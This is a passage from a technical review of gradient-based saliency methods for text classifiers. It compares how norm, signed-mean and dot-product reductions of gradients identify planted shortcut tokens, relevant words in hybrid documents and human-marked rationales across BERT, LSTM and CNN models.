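The signed mean's precision stays between 0.38 and 0.45, or between 0.34 and 0.46 if the results for probabilities are included. Compared with the L1 norm, which ignores the signs of the derivatives, averaging the same derivatives with their signs lowers the precision from almost 1 to about 0.4.

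The mean rank shows how the signed mean fails. On IMDB with a single planted token, it put the token first in 41 per cent of the texts, yet the mean rank was 132. If r is the average rank in the other 59 per cent, then

$$0.41 \times 1 + 0.59\,r = 132, \qquad r \approx 223 .$$

This average is close to the bottom of the ranking for a typical review. Bastings and colleagues tabulate a random ordering only for the LSTM, where the planted token's mean rank on IMDB was 120. A random ordering puts the token in the middle of the ranking on average, so the LSTM's reviews averaged about 239 tokens. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so the same reviews should be somewhat longer for BERT. The signed mean therefore probably puts the planted token either first or far down the ranking in most reviews.

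A large gradient with an unstable sign would produce this pattern. The norms show that the planted token's derivatives are large, but after cancellation their mean can have either sign. If both signs are equally likely, the token can rank first at most half the time, however strongly the model relies on it. BERT's 41 per cent for a single token on SST2 is close to the 43 per cent from the idealised calculation above.

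The same account predicts a mean rank no better than chance. A token that is equally likely to rank tenth from the top or tenth from the bottom has an average rank in the middle, like a randomly placed token. But the precision of 0.41 is far above chance, since the precision of random ordering on IMDB rounds to 0.00 for the LSTM. The signed mean often gives the right token an extreme score with the wrong sign, so the mean rank alone might wrongly suggest that the scores contain no information about the shortcut.

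The results for pairs offer a rough check. If both planted tokens have very large gradients with independent signs, both land at the top in a quarter of the texts, and at least one is near the bottom in the rest. The mean rank should therefore be about three quarters of the text's length. By the symmetry argument, the length is about twice the mean rank of a single token, so the predicted mean ranks for pairs are 198 on IMDB, 72 on Toxicity and 18 on SST2. The measured values for the two kinds of pair were 203 and 206 on IMDB, 70 and 72 on Toxicity, and 21 for both on SST2, where the fit is looser.

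These calculations are inferences from published averages, and they cannot separate ordinary cancellation from the effect of LayerNorm, which forces the exact signed mean at BERT's word embeddings to be zero. Rounding errors tend to grow with the size of the numbers being added, so a token with a huge gradient would still tend to get the largest error, positive or negative, and a developer would see the same thing in both cases. Printing the scores for each text, or repeating the calculation at higher numerical precision, would show which explanation is right.

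The dot product did no better than the signed mean overall, with precision between 0.29 and 0.59, and its failures look similar. On IMDB it ranked the single planted token first in 59 per cent of texts, and in the rest the token's average rank was about 257. On SST2 the average rank when it missed was about 24, in sentences that probably had about that many tokens. The dot product therefore seems to have given the planted token an extreme score most of the time, but often with the wrong sign. LayerNorm distorts the dot product, which could explain this. Sorting by absolute value might have recovered many of the missed tokens, but the experiment did not test this.

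### More expensive methods did not beat the norms

On BERT, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline matched the precision of the plain dot product to two decimal places in all nine settings. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 did not change this.

The choice of baseline mattered more. When Bastings and colleagues started the path from the embedding of BERT's [MASK] token and differentiated the logit, precision on IMDB rose from 0.59 to 0.99 for the single-token shortcut. In the other eight settings, it stayed between 0.47 and 0.71. All these versions summed the signed attributions of a token's embedding entries, so the experiment does not show how integrated gradients would perform with a norm instead.

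LIME came closer to the norms. Its best version for BERT replaced words with the placeholder for unknown words and ran the classifier on 3,000 altered copies of each text. It found single tokens almost as reliably as the norms, with precision of 0.98 to 1.00, but its precision fell to between 0.59 and 0.88 on pairs. The norms did better on every pair and needed only one gradient per text.

### The LSTM reverses much of the order

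The next table gives the same two measures for the LSTM, with the random ordering in the last column.

| Setting | L1 norm | L2 norm | Signed mean | Dot product | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.96 / 1 | 0.95 / 1 | 0.28 / 7 | 1.00 / 1 | 0.06 / 11 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.50 / 11 | 0.50 / 11 | 0.23 / 21 | 0.76 / 8 | 0.10 / 16 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.51 / 15 | 0.51 / 15 | 0.28 / 20 | 0.92 / 3 | 0.10 / 17 |
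| IMDB, single token | 1.00 / 1 | 1.00 / 1 | 0.25 / 152 | 1.00 / 1 | 0.00 / 120 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.50 / 22 | 0.50 / 22 | 0.27 / 123 | 0.35 / 212 | 0.01 / 161 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 / 51 | 0.52 / 50 | 0.20 / 153 | 0.81 / 24 | 0.01 / 162 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.29 / 2 | 0.37 / 2 | 0.59 / 6 | 1.00 / 1 | 0.03 / 27 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.53 / 26 | 0.54 / 26 | 0.48 / 31 | 0.68 / 16 | 0.07 / 36 |
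| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.55 / 13 | 0.56 / 13 | 0.60 / 21 | 0.88 / 5 | 0.06 / 36 |

The norms still find single tokens in film reviews almost perfectly, but their precision on pairs is only about 0.5, probably because they consistently find one of the two tokens and miss the other. How low they rank the missed token depends on the dataset. On IMDB, the mean rank would be about 120 if one token always came first and the other had a random position. The measured mean ranks were 22 for the token in context and about 50 for the ordered pair, so the second token was still in the upper part of the list. On SST2, the same calculation gives about 13 and the measured values were 11 and 15, so the second token was hardly distinguishable from an ordinary word.

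The dot product is the best of the four rules for this model. It beats both norms in seven settings, ties with them on single tokens in IMDB, and loses only on IMDB's token in context. In that setting, its mean rank was 212, worse than the random ordering's 161. One of the two tokens must often have been near the bottom, which suggests a strongly negative score. With the norms, which ignore direction, the top 22 tokens were enough on average to cover both.

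The dot product may succeed because it takes the size of the embedding into account. The LSTM has no LayerNorm at its input, so training can make a token influential by giving it a long embedding, even if the gradient at that token is modest. The dot product would reflect this influence, while a norm of the gradient would not. Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple test would be to compare the lengths of the planted tokens' embeddings with those of ordinary words.

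On Toxicity with a single planted token, the signed mean has a precision of 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the L1 norm and 0.37 for the L2 norm. But when the norms failed to rank the planted token first, they typically ranked it second or third, while the signed mean's misses had an average rank of about 13. A developer who looks only at the top word would therefore prefer the signed mean here, but one who reads the top three would be better off with a norm.

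This is also the only setting in either table where the L1 and L2 norms differ by more than 0.01. The gap of 0.08 is weak evidence for preferring L2 to L1, because it comes from a single training run and both norms had the same rounded mean rank.

### The dispute over a 12 per cent success rate

A similar experiment from the same year had a much more pessimistic result. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for ways to find misleading patterns in training data. They evaluated methods that score the words of an input, as gradients do, together with methods that trace a prediction back to influential training examples.

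In one test, Bastings and colleagues used plain and integrated gradients to look for single-token shortcuts in SST2. They report that the shortcut token ranked first only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that gradients are nearly useless for finding even the simplest shortcut.

Bastings and colleagues blame the reduction, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used the signed mean for both methods rather than the unsigned L2 norm. On BERT, the L2 norm found single-token shortcuts in SST2 with a precision of 0.99, even though it discards the sign.

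The signed mean probably explains part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, the same rule still found single tokens in SST2 41 per cent of the time. The two models may also have relied on their shortcuts to different degrees. The artificial tokens #0 and #1 often contradicted the review, and accuracy tests showed that the model followed them. If the shortcut in the other experiment agreed with the reviews' actual sentiment, the model could have classified those reviews from their ordinary words, in which case a faithful method should not always rank the shortcut first.

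Applying the L2 norm to the model from the other experiment would distinguish between the two explanations. A success rate near 100 per cent would indicate that the signed mean caused the low rate. If the rate stayed low, the more likely cause would be that the model relies on the shortcut only to a limited extent.

### How far the results carry

It is still unclear why the norms work so much better for BERT than for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections may be one reason. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the gradient bypasses the layer unchanged during backpropagation. This could make the gradient at the embeddings less noisy.

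They did not test the idea, and BERT differs from the LSTM in many other ways, including size, pretraining on large amounts of text, and LayerNorm. General noise also explains the LSTM's results poorly. Its gradient norms identified single tokens almost perfectly in reviews of more than 200 tokens, where noise could have pushed any of many other words to the top. The failure on pairs was much more regular than noise would suggest, with a precision close to 0.5 on all three datasets. Training otherwise identical networks with and without residual connections would be a better test than comparing BERT with an LSTM.

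The numbers come from one trained copy of each model and a single run. This matters little for the gap between the norms and the signed mean on BERT, which is large in all nine settings, but a second training run could change which rule comes out ahead in isolated results, such as the LSTM's scores on Toxicity.

The use of artificial tokens is another limit. Ordinary words appear many times in BERT's pretraining data, but #0 and #1 first appear in the classification data. If their embeddings remained shorter than those of ordinary words, LayerNorm would enlarge their gradients, and the norms would rank them highly partly for that reason. The test sets cannot rule this out, because every text in them contains a complete shortcut, so a method that simply highlighted unfamiliar tokens would get a perfect score. A useful control would be to check that the norms rank a token lower in texts that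 contain only one token of a pair, where it has no effect on the label. It would also help to repeat the test with ordinary words, which Bastings and colleagues mention is possible as long as no example in the data contradicts the shortcut.

The shortcuts are also simple compared with many that models learn. For instance, a classifier that compares two sentences may rely on how many words they share, a cue that no single token carries. Bastings and colleagues restricted the test to individual words and pairs because coloured text can display them, and they doubt that a reader could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. A method with high precision can therefore locate a cue, but the developer still has to work out the rule behind it. In the ordered-pair setting, the scores do not show that the order matters, even though the norms highlight #0 and #1 almost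 without error.

All the tests used English texts with two possible labels. Bastings and colleagues caution that results may differ for models of another size or depth, or with other components, and this caution applies to today's much larger language models. They present the procedure as one for developers to rerun with whatever kind of shortcut worries them. Rerunning it takes little compute for a classifier of BERT's size, since all their experiments together took 35 hours on four-core accelerators. But it requires training the model twice, with and without the shortcut, so it is harder to apply to a large model that its users can only prompt.

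## Tests on texts built so that the relevant words are known

Tests with planted shortcuts require a specially trained model. Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers instead inferred the relevant words from how a text or task was made. They tested recurrent and convolutional networks, and the L2 norm did badly throughout. The later planted-token experiment partly confirmed this for an LSTM, where the dot product usually beat both norms, but found the opposite for BERT. The older tests also give credit for the right sign, which puts the L2 norm at a disadvantage even when it finds words that the model uses.

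### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues ran the largest of these studies in 2018. They trained classifiers on two English collections, newsgroup posts on 20 topics and Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. They then split the test texts into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. If a classifier assigns a hybrid document to "electronics", the most relevant word for that decision should be in a sentence from an electronics post. An explanation method therefore scores a hit if its top-ranked word is in a sentence from a text labelled with the predicted class.

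The experimenters discarded documents whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences. This removed less than 0.1 per cent of the Yelp documents, leaving about 7,550, and 14 to 20 per cent of the newsgroup documents, leaving just over 3,000.

They trained five kinds of network on each collection:

- an LSTM and a GRU, a related recurrent network with fewer gates, both reading the text in both directions;
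- a convolutional network (CNN), which slides filters over five words at a time and keeps each filter's strongest response;
- a QLSTM and a QGRU, "quasi-recurrent" networks that apply a convolution first and then combine its results in sequence through gates.

The table below covers all eight of their gradient methods. The integrated versions average 50 gradients along the path from all-zero embeddings. The integrated L2 score is the length of this averaged gradient, without multiplying it by the embedding.

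Each cell gives the share of hits for the L2 norm, then for the dot product. The last column is for a word picked at random.

| Data and network | Single, logit | Single, probability | Integrated, logit | Integrated, probability | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, GRU | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Yelp, QGRU | 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.67 |
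| Yelp, LSTM | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Yelp, QLSTM | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Yelp, CNN | 0.68 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Newsgroups, GRU | 0.45 / 0.79 | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Newsgroups, QGRU | 0.47 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.72 | 0.32 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.19 |
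| Newsgroups, LSTM | 0.25 / 0.59 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.26 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Newsgroups, QLSTM | 0.33 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.23 / 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Newsgroups, CNN | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.21 |

The dot product scores highest in every comparison. On Yelp, the L2 norm is never more than 0.03 better than picking a word at random for the four recurrent and quasi-recurrent networks. Random picks do well there because the winning class usually supplies about two thirds of the words. On the newsgroups, where a random pick scores about 0.2, the L2 norm does quite well for the CNN but barely beats chance for the LSTM.

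The choice between logit and probability matters most on Yelp, where using the probability instead of the logit raised the CNN's dot-product score from 0.86 to 0.95. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the two-class softmax, where the gradient of the "positive" logit misses evidence that works by lowering the "negative" logit.

### Subject–verb agreement

The same study used a task in which the relevant word can be far from the prediction. A network reads an English Wikipedia sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the answer depends on "children", although "telescope" is closer to the verb. When the network predicts correctly, a method scores a hit if it ranks the subject as the most important word.

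Poerner and colleagues trained four networks that read from left to right, with 50-dimensional embeddings, and tested them on about 1.4 million sentences. The table is laid out as before, except that the last column gives the score for always picking the word just before the verb. Picking a word at random finds the subject 27 per cent of the time.

| Network | Single, logit | Single, probability | Integrated, logit | Integrated, probability | Last word |
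|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.48 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.66 |
| QGRU | 0.23 / 0.62 | 0.22 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.67 |
| LSTM | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.68 | 0.66 |
| QLSTM | 0.19 / 0.56 | 0.18 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.67 |

With a single gradient, the L2 norm does worse than picking the last word for all four networks, and worse than chance for the two quasi-recurrent ones. Averaging gradients helps a lot. For the QGRU and the logit, it raises the L2 norm's score from 0.23 to 0.67 and the dot product's from 0.62 to 0.87. Much of the L2 norm's failure on the QGRU therefore came from using a single local gradient, which the reduction cannot correct.

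A further test used about 20,000 sentences for which the network had predicted the wrong grammatical number. The top-ranked word should be one with the predicted number, such as a plural noun that led to a wrong plural prediction. With a single logit gradient, the L2 norm ranked such a word first in 9 to 19 per cent of cases, compared with 12 or 13 per cent for a random word. The dot product did so in 34 to 46 per cent.

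### Why the L2 norm lost

Poerner and colleagues assume that the L2 norm did badly because it has no sign. In one example that fits this explanation, an LSTM correctly predicted a plural verb after "few if any events in history", but the L2 norm of the integrated gradient ranked "history" first. That word is singular, so it may have pushed the network towards a singular verb. Even if its effect on the logit was large, the test counts ranking it first as a miss.

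Hybrid reviews have the same problem. Suppose a review has seven sentences from positive reviews and three from negative ones, each sentence contains one equally influential word, and the classifier predicts "positive". A method that ranks words perfectly by the size of their influence will pick a word from a positive sentence 70 per cent of the time. If the sentences are equally long, random guessing will do the same. The L2 norm could therefore score near chance on Yelp even if it reliably finds influential words.

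The CNN results support this explanation. The L2 norm of a single logit's gradient scored 0.68 on Yelp, where chance is 0.66, but 0.79 on the newsgroups, where chance is 0.21. With two classes, a strongly negative word probably affects the "positive" logit about as much as a strongly positive word does. Ignoring the sign does less harm with 20 topics, because there is no particular reason for a word about hockey to affect the logit for electronics.

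But the sign cannot explain everything, because the L2 norm always discards it and still scored only 0.25 for the LSTM on the newsgroups. The LSTM's gradients seem to have been poor in other ways too, as its dot product reached only 0.59, compared with 0.89 for the CNN. Poerner and colleagues had suspected the flat-function problem that integrated gradients address, but averaging over 50 steps hardly helped. They suggest that the integral may need smaller steps.

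They attribute the dot product's success on the CNN to the network's activation function, which is linear for positive inputs, so the gradient describes contributions exactly. A GRU keeps its hidden values between −1 and 1, where its activation functions are close to linear.

For recurrent networks, they still recommended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT over the dot product. LRP passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. DeepLIFT does something similar relative to a baseline input. For the LSTM on newsgroups, LRP scored 0.79. They also recommended their own variant of LIME for tasks where short phrases can determine the answer. They considered the dot product a good alternative for CNNs and possibly GRUs.

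### Adding and subtracting numbers

An arithmetic task avoids uncertainty about what a word means. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each step of the sequence is a vector with two entries. At the two relevant steps, the first entry is the number to be added or subtracted and the second is zero. At all other steps, the first entry is zero and the second is an irrelevant number. A good explanation should give the two relevant steps scores that match their numbers and give all other steps a score of zero.

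Over 50 trained networks, the dot product's scores for addition had an average correlation above 0.999 with each of the two numbers, and the relevant steps received 99.7 per cent of the total absolute score. For subtraction, the correlations were 0.979 with the first number and −0.988 with the second, which is subtracted. Setting each input to zero and measuring the change, which takes more computation, worked for addition but gave the relevant steps only 25 per cent of the total for subtraction. The training inputs always contained two numbers, so the networks probably did not work properly when one was removed.

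Arras and colleagues give no figures for the L2 norm, which they left out of the table because it "performs poorly". The algebra shows why it would. The simplest network that solves the addition task sums the first entries of all the vectors:

$$f(x) = \sum_t x_{t,1}, \qquad \nabla_{x_t} f = (1, 0) \text{ at every step } t .$$

At every step, the gradient has an L2 norm of 1, an L1 norm of 1 and a signed mean of ½, so none of the three separates the relevant steps from the others. The dot product is x_{t,1}, which is the number itself at a relevant step and zero elsewhere.

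The flat L2 scores correctly measure sensitivity, since changing the first entry of any step would change the sum. But the task is to identify how much each existing input contributed, which the dot product estimates. The task also favours the dot product because the irrelevant steps have exactly zero in their first entry. Word embeddings have no such zeros, so a near-perfect score here is a minimum requirement and is weak evidence of how well the dot product will work on text.

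The paper does give L2 figures for a five-class sentiment task, also with an LSTM. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words per sentence and measured the change in accuracy, on a scale where deleting random words gives 0 and deleting the words whose removal most lowers the class probability gives 100. When they deleted the highest-scoring words from correctly classified sentences, the L2 norm reached 35 and the dot product 66. A version of LRP that members of the same team had proposed earlier reached 97.

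They also started from misclassified sentences and removed the lowest-scoring words, hoping to delete those that had counted against the true class. The dot product scored 31 and the L2 norm −18, worse than random deletion. This task requires a signed score, because a low L2 norm marks a word with little influence, such as "the", and deleting such a word rarely corrects a mistake.

### Artificial medical records

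The tests so far don't show whether the dot product wins only because it has a sign. Sushil and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence that the sign is not the only reason. They explained recurrent networks using skipgram decision lists, whose rules are built from word sequences with gaps, and they first needed a way to pick out important words. They compared the L2 norm, the sum of the gradient and the dot product on LSTMs trained to detect sepsis in their artificial records.

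Because the records followed a known labelling rule, the experimenters could make a gold list of terms that should decide the label. They ranked words by the absolute value of their scores and counted how many of the top k were on the list.

They preferred the dot product. Its sign could not have helped it in this ranking, so its advantage probably came from weighting the gradient by the embedding. The LSTM's results with planted tokens also suggested this.

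The gold list limits this evidence, and Sushil and colleagues had doubts about it themselves. If a record rules out infection, a network could classify it correctly without using any symptom words, and a faithful method would then rank those words low even if they were on the list. Sushil, Suster and Daelemans (2021) published the work again under the new title *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers*, with the same kind of synthetic sepsis data, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

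### Did the model use the right passage?

All these tests score a method against the words the model should have used, which may not be the words it did use. For hybrid documents, Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a positive review can contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. A method scores a hit if its top-ranked word is "Tuesday" in a sentence from a positive review, though the word probably had no effect, and a miss if it is "delicious" in a sentence from a negative review, though the classifier may have relied on that word. In the agreement task, "few" is a good clue to a plural verb, but it is not the subject.

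They argue that such errors make the absolute scores unreliable but leave the comparison between methods valid. The high scores of some methods partly support this argument. On Yelp, the integrated dot product picked a word from the right kind of sentence for 96 per cent of the CNN's decisions, which would be very unlikely if the strongest supporting words were often elsewhere. The assumption therefore seems sound for signed scores.

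These tests put unsigned scores such as the L2 norm at a disadvantage. A word that counts strongly against the prediction is a word the model used, but the L2 norm loses a point for ranking it first. Poerner and colleagues' full results contain 108 like-for-like comparisons of the L2 norm and the dot product, including some on 137 to 150 newsgroup posts for which a person had listed the relevant words. The dot product won 107 and tied one. This is strong evidence that the dot product is better at finding words that support a class in these networks, but weaker evidence that it is better at finding influential words.

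The hybrid test would be fairer to unsigned scores if evaluators deleted each top-ranked word and counted any large change in the class score as a success, whichever passage the word came from. It would then be a masking test, with the problems that altered inputs cause. Another option is to surround one labelled sentence with neutral text, so that the document contains little evidence against the prediction.

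None of these studies reports results for the L1 norm on constructed texts. Poerner and colleagues describe a 2017 word-deletion experiment by Ancona and colleagues, in which the L1 norm did worse than the dot product on a sentiment LSTM. Like the L2 norm, the L1 norm ignores sign, so it would probably have the same problem with hybrid documents, but these experiments cannot show which of the two norms is better.

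They did not test transformers either. The dot product's advantage depends on the embedding's size and direction carrying information about the word's contribution, and LayerNorm disrupts that information in BERT. Hybrid documents would be a convenient way to check whether the advantage holds for a newer classifier, because they require only labelled test sentences and access to the model's gradients, without retraining.

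## Tests by masking and by human rationales

Results from constructed texts, such as shuffled sentences or columns of numbers, may not carry over to deployed classifiers, which process ordinary text. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared the mean with the L2 norm on ordinary texts in which people had marked the words that justify the label. The L2 norm usually did better, even on the kinds of network where the dot product had done better than the L2 norm in constructed texts. For one of the three gradient methods, however, the mean did as well as the L2 norm, probably because the software took absolute values before averaging.

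### Texts, models and methods

The study used three English datasets:

- e-SNLI contains pairs of short sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A pair has 27 tokens on average, about 5 of them marked. In one contradictory pair, the marked words are "holds a stick" in the first sentence and "empty-handed" in the second.
- Movie Reviews contains long reviews labelled by sentiment, with an average of 835 tokens, 56 of them marked. It is small, with 1,399 reviews for training and 199 for testing.
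- Tweet Sentiment Extraction contains tweets of about 20 tokens, half of them marked.

On each dataset, Atanasova and colleagues trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT base five times each, with different random seeds. As a control, they also kept five untrained copies of each model, with random weights. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes. BERT did best on all three datasets, with an F1 of 0.892 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.793 for the LSTM and 0.768 for the CNN. The LSTM learned little from the film reviews, where its F1 was 0.567.

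The study used three gradient methods. Saliency is the plain gradient, and InputXGradient is the gradient times the input. Guided Backpropagation passes back only non-negative gradient values at the network's ReLUs, which are activation functions that output zero for any negative input. Each method produces a vector per token, which the experimenters reduced once with the mean and once with the L2 norm. They chose these two because they considered them the most common in earlier work.

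The two versions of InputXGradient differ only in the reduction, so comparing them separates the effect of the reduction from that of multiplying by the embedding. If the mean keeps the signs, the version that uses it is equivalent to the dot product of the gradient and the embedding.

The study also included LIME, Occlusion and Shapley Value Sampling, which need no reduction. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with a zero value and measures the change in the output. Shapley Value Sampling averages a token's effect over many random combinations of the other tokens.

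### How the two rankings are scored

Mean average precision (MAP) measures plausibility. For one text, let R be the set of marked tokens and r(t) the rank of token t. Average precision is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_{r(t)} \cap R\,|}{r(t)} .$$

For each marked token, the formula computes the share of tokens up to and including its rank that are marked, then averages these shares. If two of six tokens are marked and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. If the second marked token drops to last place, its share falls to 2/6 and the average precision to 0.67. MAP is the mean of the average precision over all texts, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

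The MAP of a random ranking depends on how much of the text the annotators marked. It is 0.297 on e-SNLI, 0.079 on film reviews and 0.573 on tweets, so a MAP of 0.6 is good on e-SNLI but close to chance on tweets.

To measure faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 10 per cent of tokens in each text with a mask token, then the top 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent, and measured the model's performance each time. If P(q) is the F1 after masking q per cent, the score is the area under the curve,

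$$\text{masking area} = \int_0^{100} P(q)\,dq ,$$

estimated from the eleven measurements. This equals 100 times the average F1 along the curve. A lower area is better, because masking the words a model relies on should damage its performance early. The formula printed in the paper uses the loss of performance instead of P(q), which would make a higher area better. But the results table treats lower scores as better, and its numbers fit a curve of remaining performance.

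### BERT on e-SNLI

The table gives the average scores of the five trained BERT models. A random ranking has a MAP of 0.297 and a masking area of 56.05.

| Method | MAP, mean | MAP, L2 norm | Masking area, mean | Masking area, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.614 | 0.615 | 37.98 | 38.01 |
| InputXGradient | 0.356 | 0.624 | 56.98 | 37.05 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.340 | 0.615 | 53.43 | 38.01 |

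With the L2 norm, all three methods have about twice the MAP of a random ranking and a much lower masking area. With the mean, InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation are close to random on both measures, but Saliency hardly changes. The standard deviation between seeds is at most 0.012 for MAP and about 2 for the masking area, far smaller than the gaps.

The random baseline for masking may contain an error. For BERT on e-SNLI, the paper reports the same area and standard deviation, 56.05 ± 0.71, for Shapley Value Sampling and the random ranking, so one may have been copied from the other. This doesn't affect the comparison between the mean and the L2 norm.

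### Why the mean hurt only two methods

Atanasova and colleagues conjecture that the mean did badly because averaging many values smooths out the differences, whereas the L2 norm amplifies large and small values. If so, Saliency should have done badly too, since its mean is also taken over 768 entries per token. Dividing every token's total by 768 also cannot change the ranking.

More likely, the three methods averaged different things. In the Captum library's source code, the Saliency method returns the absolute value of each gradient entry by default, so averaging its output over the embedding gives the mean of absolute values. Captum's InputXGradient keeps the signs. A Stanford course notebook by Potts shows it alongside a direct calculation of gradient times input with no absolute value.

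This is an inference, since the paper does not name its software and Captum's default could have been different in 2020. The published results for Guided Backpropagation provide a good check. Standard BERT uses the GELU activation function instead of ReLU, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to alter and should return the plain gradient, as Saliency does before taking absolute values.

The L2 results support this. On e-SNLI, Saliency and Guided Backpropagation have the same MAP (0.615) and masking area (38.01), with identical standard deviations. With the mean, the MAP is 0.614 for Saliency but 0.340 for Guided Backpropagation, which shouldn't happen if both methods average the same gradients. The difference would be explained if Saliency takes absolute values first, because this doesn't affect the L2 norm but prevents positive and negative entries from cancelling in the mean.

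For the CNN on e-SNLI, the L2 versions of Saliency and Guided Backpropagation both have a MAP of 0.600 and a masking area of 34.16, again with identical standard deviations. This is surprising because the CNN contains ReLUs, and it suggests that the software did not apply Guided Backpropagation's change to them. The mean versions differ sharply, with a MAP of 0.600 for Saliency and 0.269 for Guided Backpropagation. On tweets, the corresponding scores are 0.816 and 0.501 for the CNN, and 0.710 and 0.527 for the LSTM.

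Vector length offers a weaker test of the smoothing explanation. The LSTM's embeddings for tweets had 50 entries, compared with 300 for the CNN and 768 for BERT. If averaging over more entries made the scores worse, the gap between the two means should grow with vector length. The gap in masking area does grow, from 6.5 points for the LSTM to 9.2 for the CNN and 18.4 for BERT, but the gap in MAP is 0.18, 0.31 and 0.14, respectively. The networks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm or rule out the explanation.

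LayerNorm may reduce BERT's signed means for Guided Backpropagation to just rounding errors, as it may have done in the planted-token tests. Their MAP is only slightly above that of a random order, which is consistent with this explanation.

The published scores also suggest that the experimenters' "L2 norm" was a true L2 norm rather than an L1 norm. An L1 norm would have ranked tokens exactly as the mean of absolute values does, so the two Saliency rows would match. For BERT on e-SNLI, their masking areas differ by 0.03, while the L2 versions of Saliency and Guided Backpropagation agree to every printed digit. However, the 0.03 difference is small enough that rounding could have caused it.

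If this reading is right, the Saliency results compare the L1 and L2 norms on natural text. For the CNN and the LSTM, the two MAP scores differ by at most 0.001 on every dataset, and the masking areas differ by less than 0.6 points in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The two norms also give nearly identical results in BERT's planted-token tests.

Because of this ambiguity, the good scores for "Saliency with the mean" may have encouraged other researchers, such as Pezeshkpour and colleagues, to average raw gradients, which would give them the much worse results listed under Guided Backpropagation.

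### The dot product on other models and datasets

The next table compares the mean and L2 norm reductions of InputXGradient in the remaining eight settings. Each pair lists the mean first.

| Model and dataset | MAP | Random MAP | Masking area |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 0.118 / 0.193 | 0.079 | 64.47 / 50.22 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.620 / 0.774 | 0.573 | 55.52 / 37.04 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.435 / 0.580 | 0.297 | 47.06 / 31.55 |
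| CNN, film reviews | 0.121 / 0.113 | 0.079 | 62.05 / 49.20 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.736 / 0.774 | 0.573 | 64.45 / 35.86 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.364 / 0.511 | 0.297 | 49.52 / 37.95 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 0.098 / 0.110 | 0.079 | 43.57 / 36.03 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.570 / 0.697 | 0.573 | 48.71 / 36.75 |

The L2 norm wins 17 of the 18 comparisons, including BERT on e-SNLI. The exception is the CNN's MAP on film reviews, where the mean scores 0.121 and the L2 norm 0.113. The standard deviations are 0.003 and 0.004, so the mean's advantage is small but probably not due to one seed. When the same CNN is tested by masking on film reviews, the mean's area is 13 points worse than the L2 norm's.

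Multiplying the gradient by the embedding matters much less than the choice of reduction. With the L2 norm, it raises BERT's MAP on e-SNLI from 0.615 to 0.624 but lowers the CNN's from 0.600 to 0.580. BERT may benefit because the multiplication partly cancels LayerNorm's distortion of the gradient's length, which doesn't occur in the CNN.

Training accounts for BERT's agreement with annotators, but not for all of the LSTM's. With the L2 norm of the plain gradient, BERT's MAP on e-SNLI was 0.255 before training, below the random ranking, and 0.615 after. An untrained LSTM scored 0.410 with the same method, more than the trained LSTM scored with the dot product. On film reviews, training raised the LSTM's L2 score only from 0.106 to 0.108. Part of the L2 norm's lead on the LSTM therefore comes from the network's structure, perhaps because the network produces larger gradients at certain positions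 in the text.

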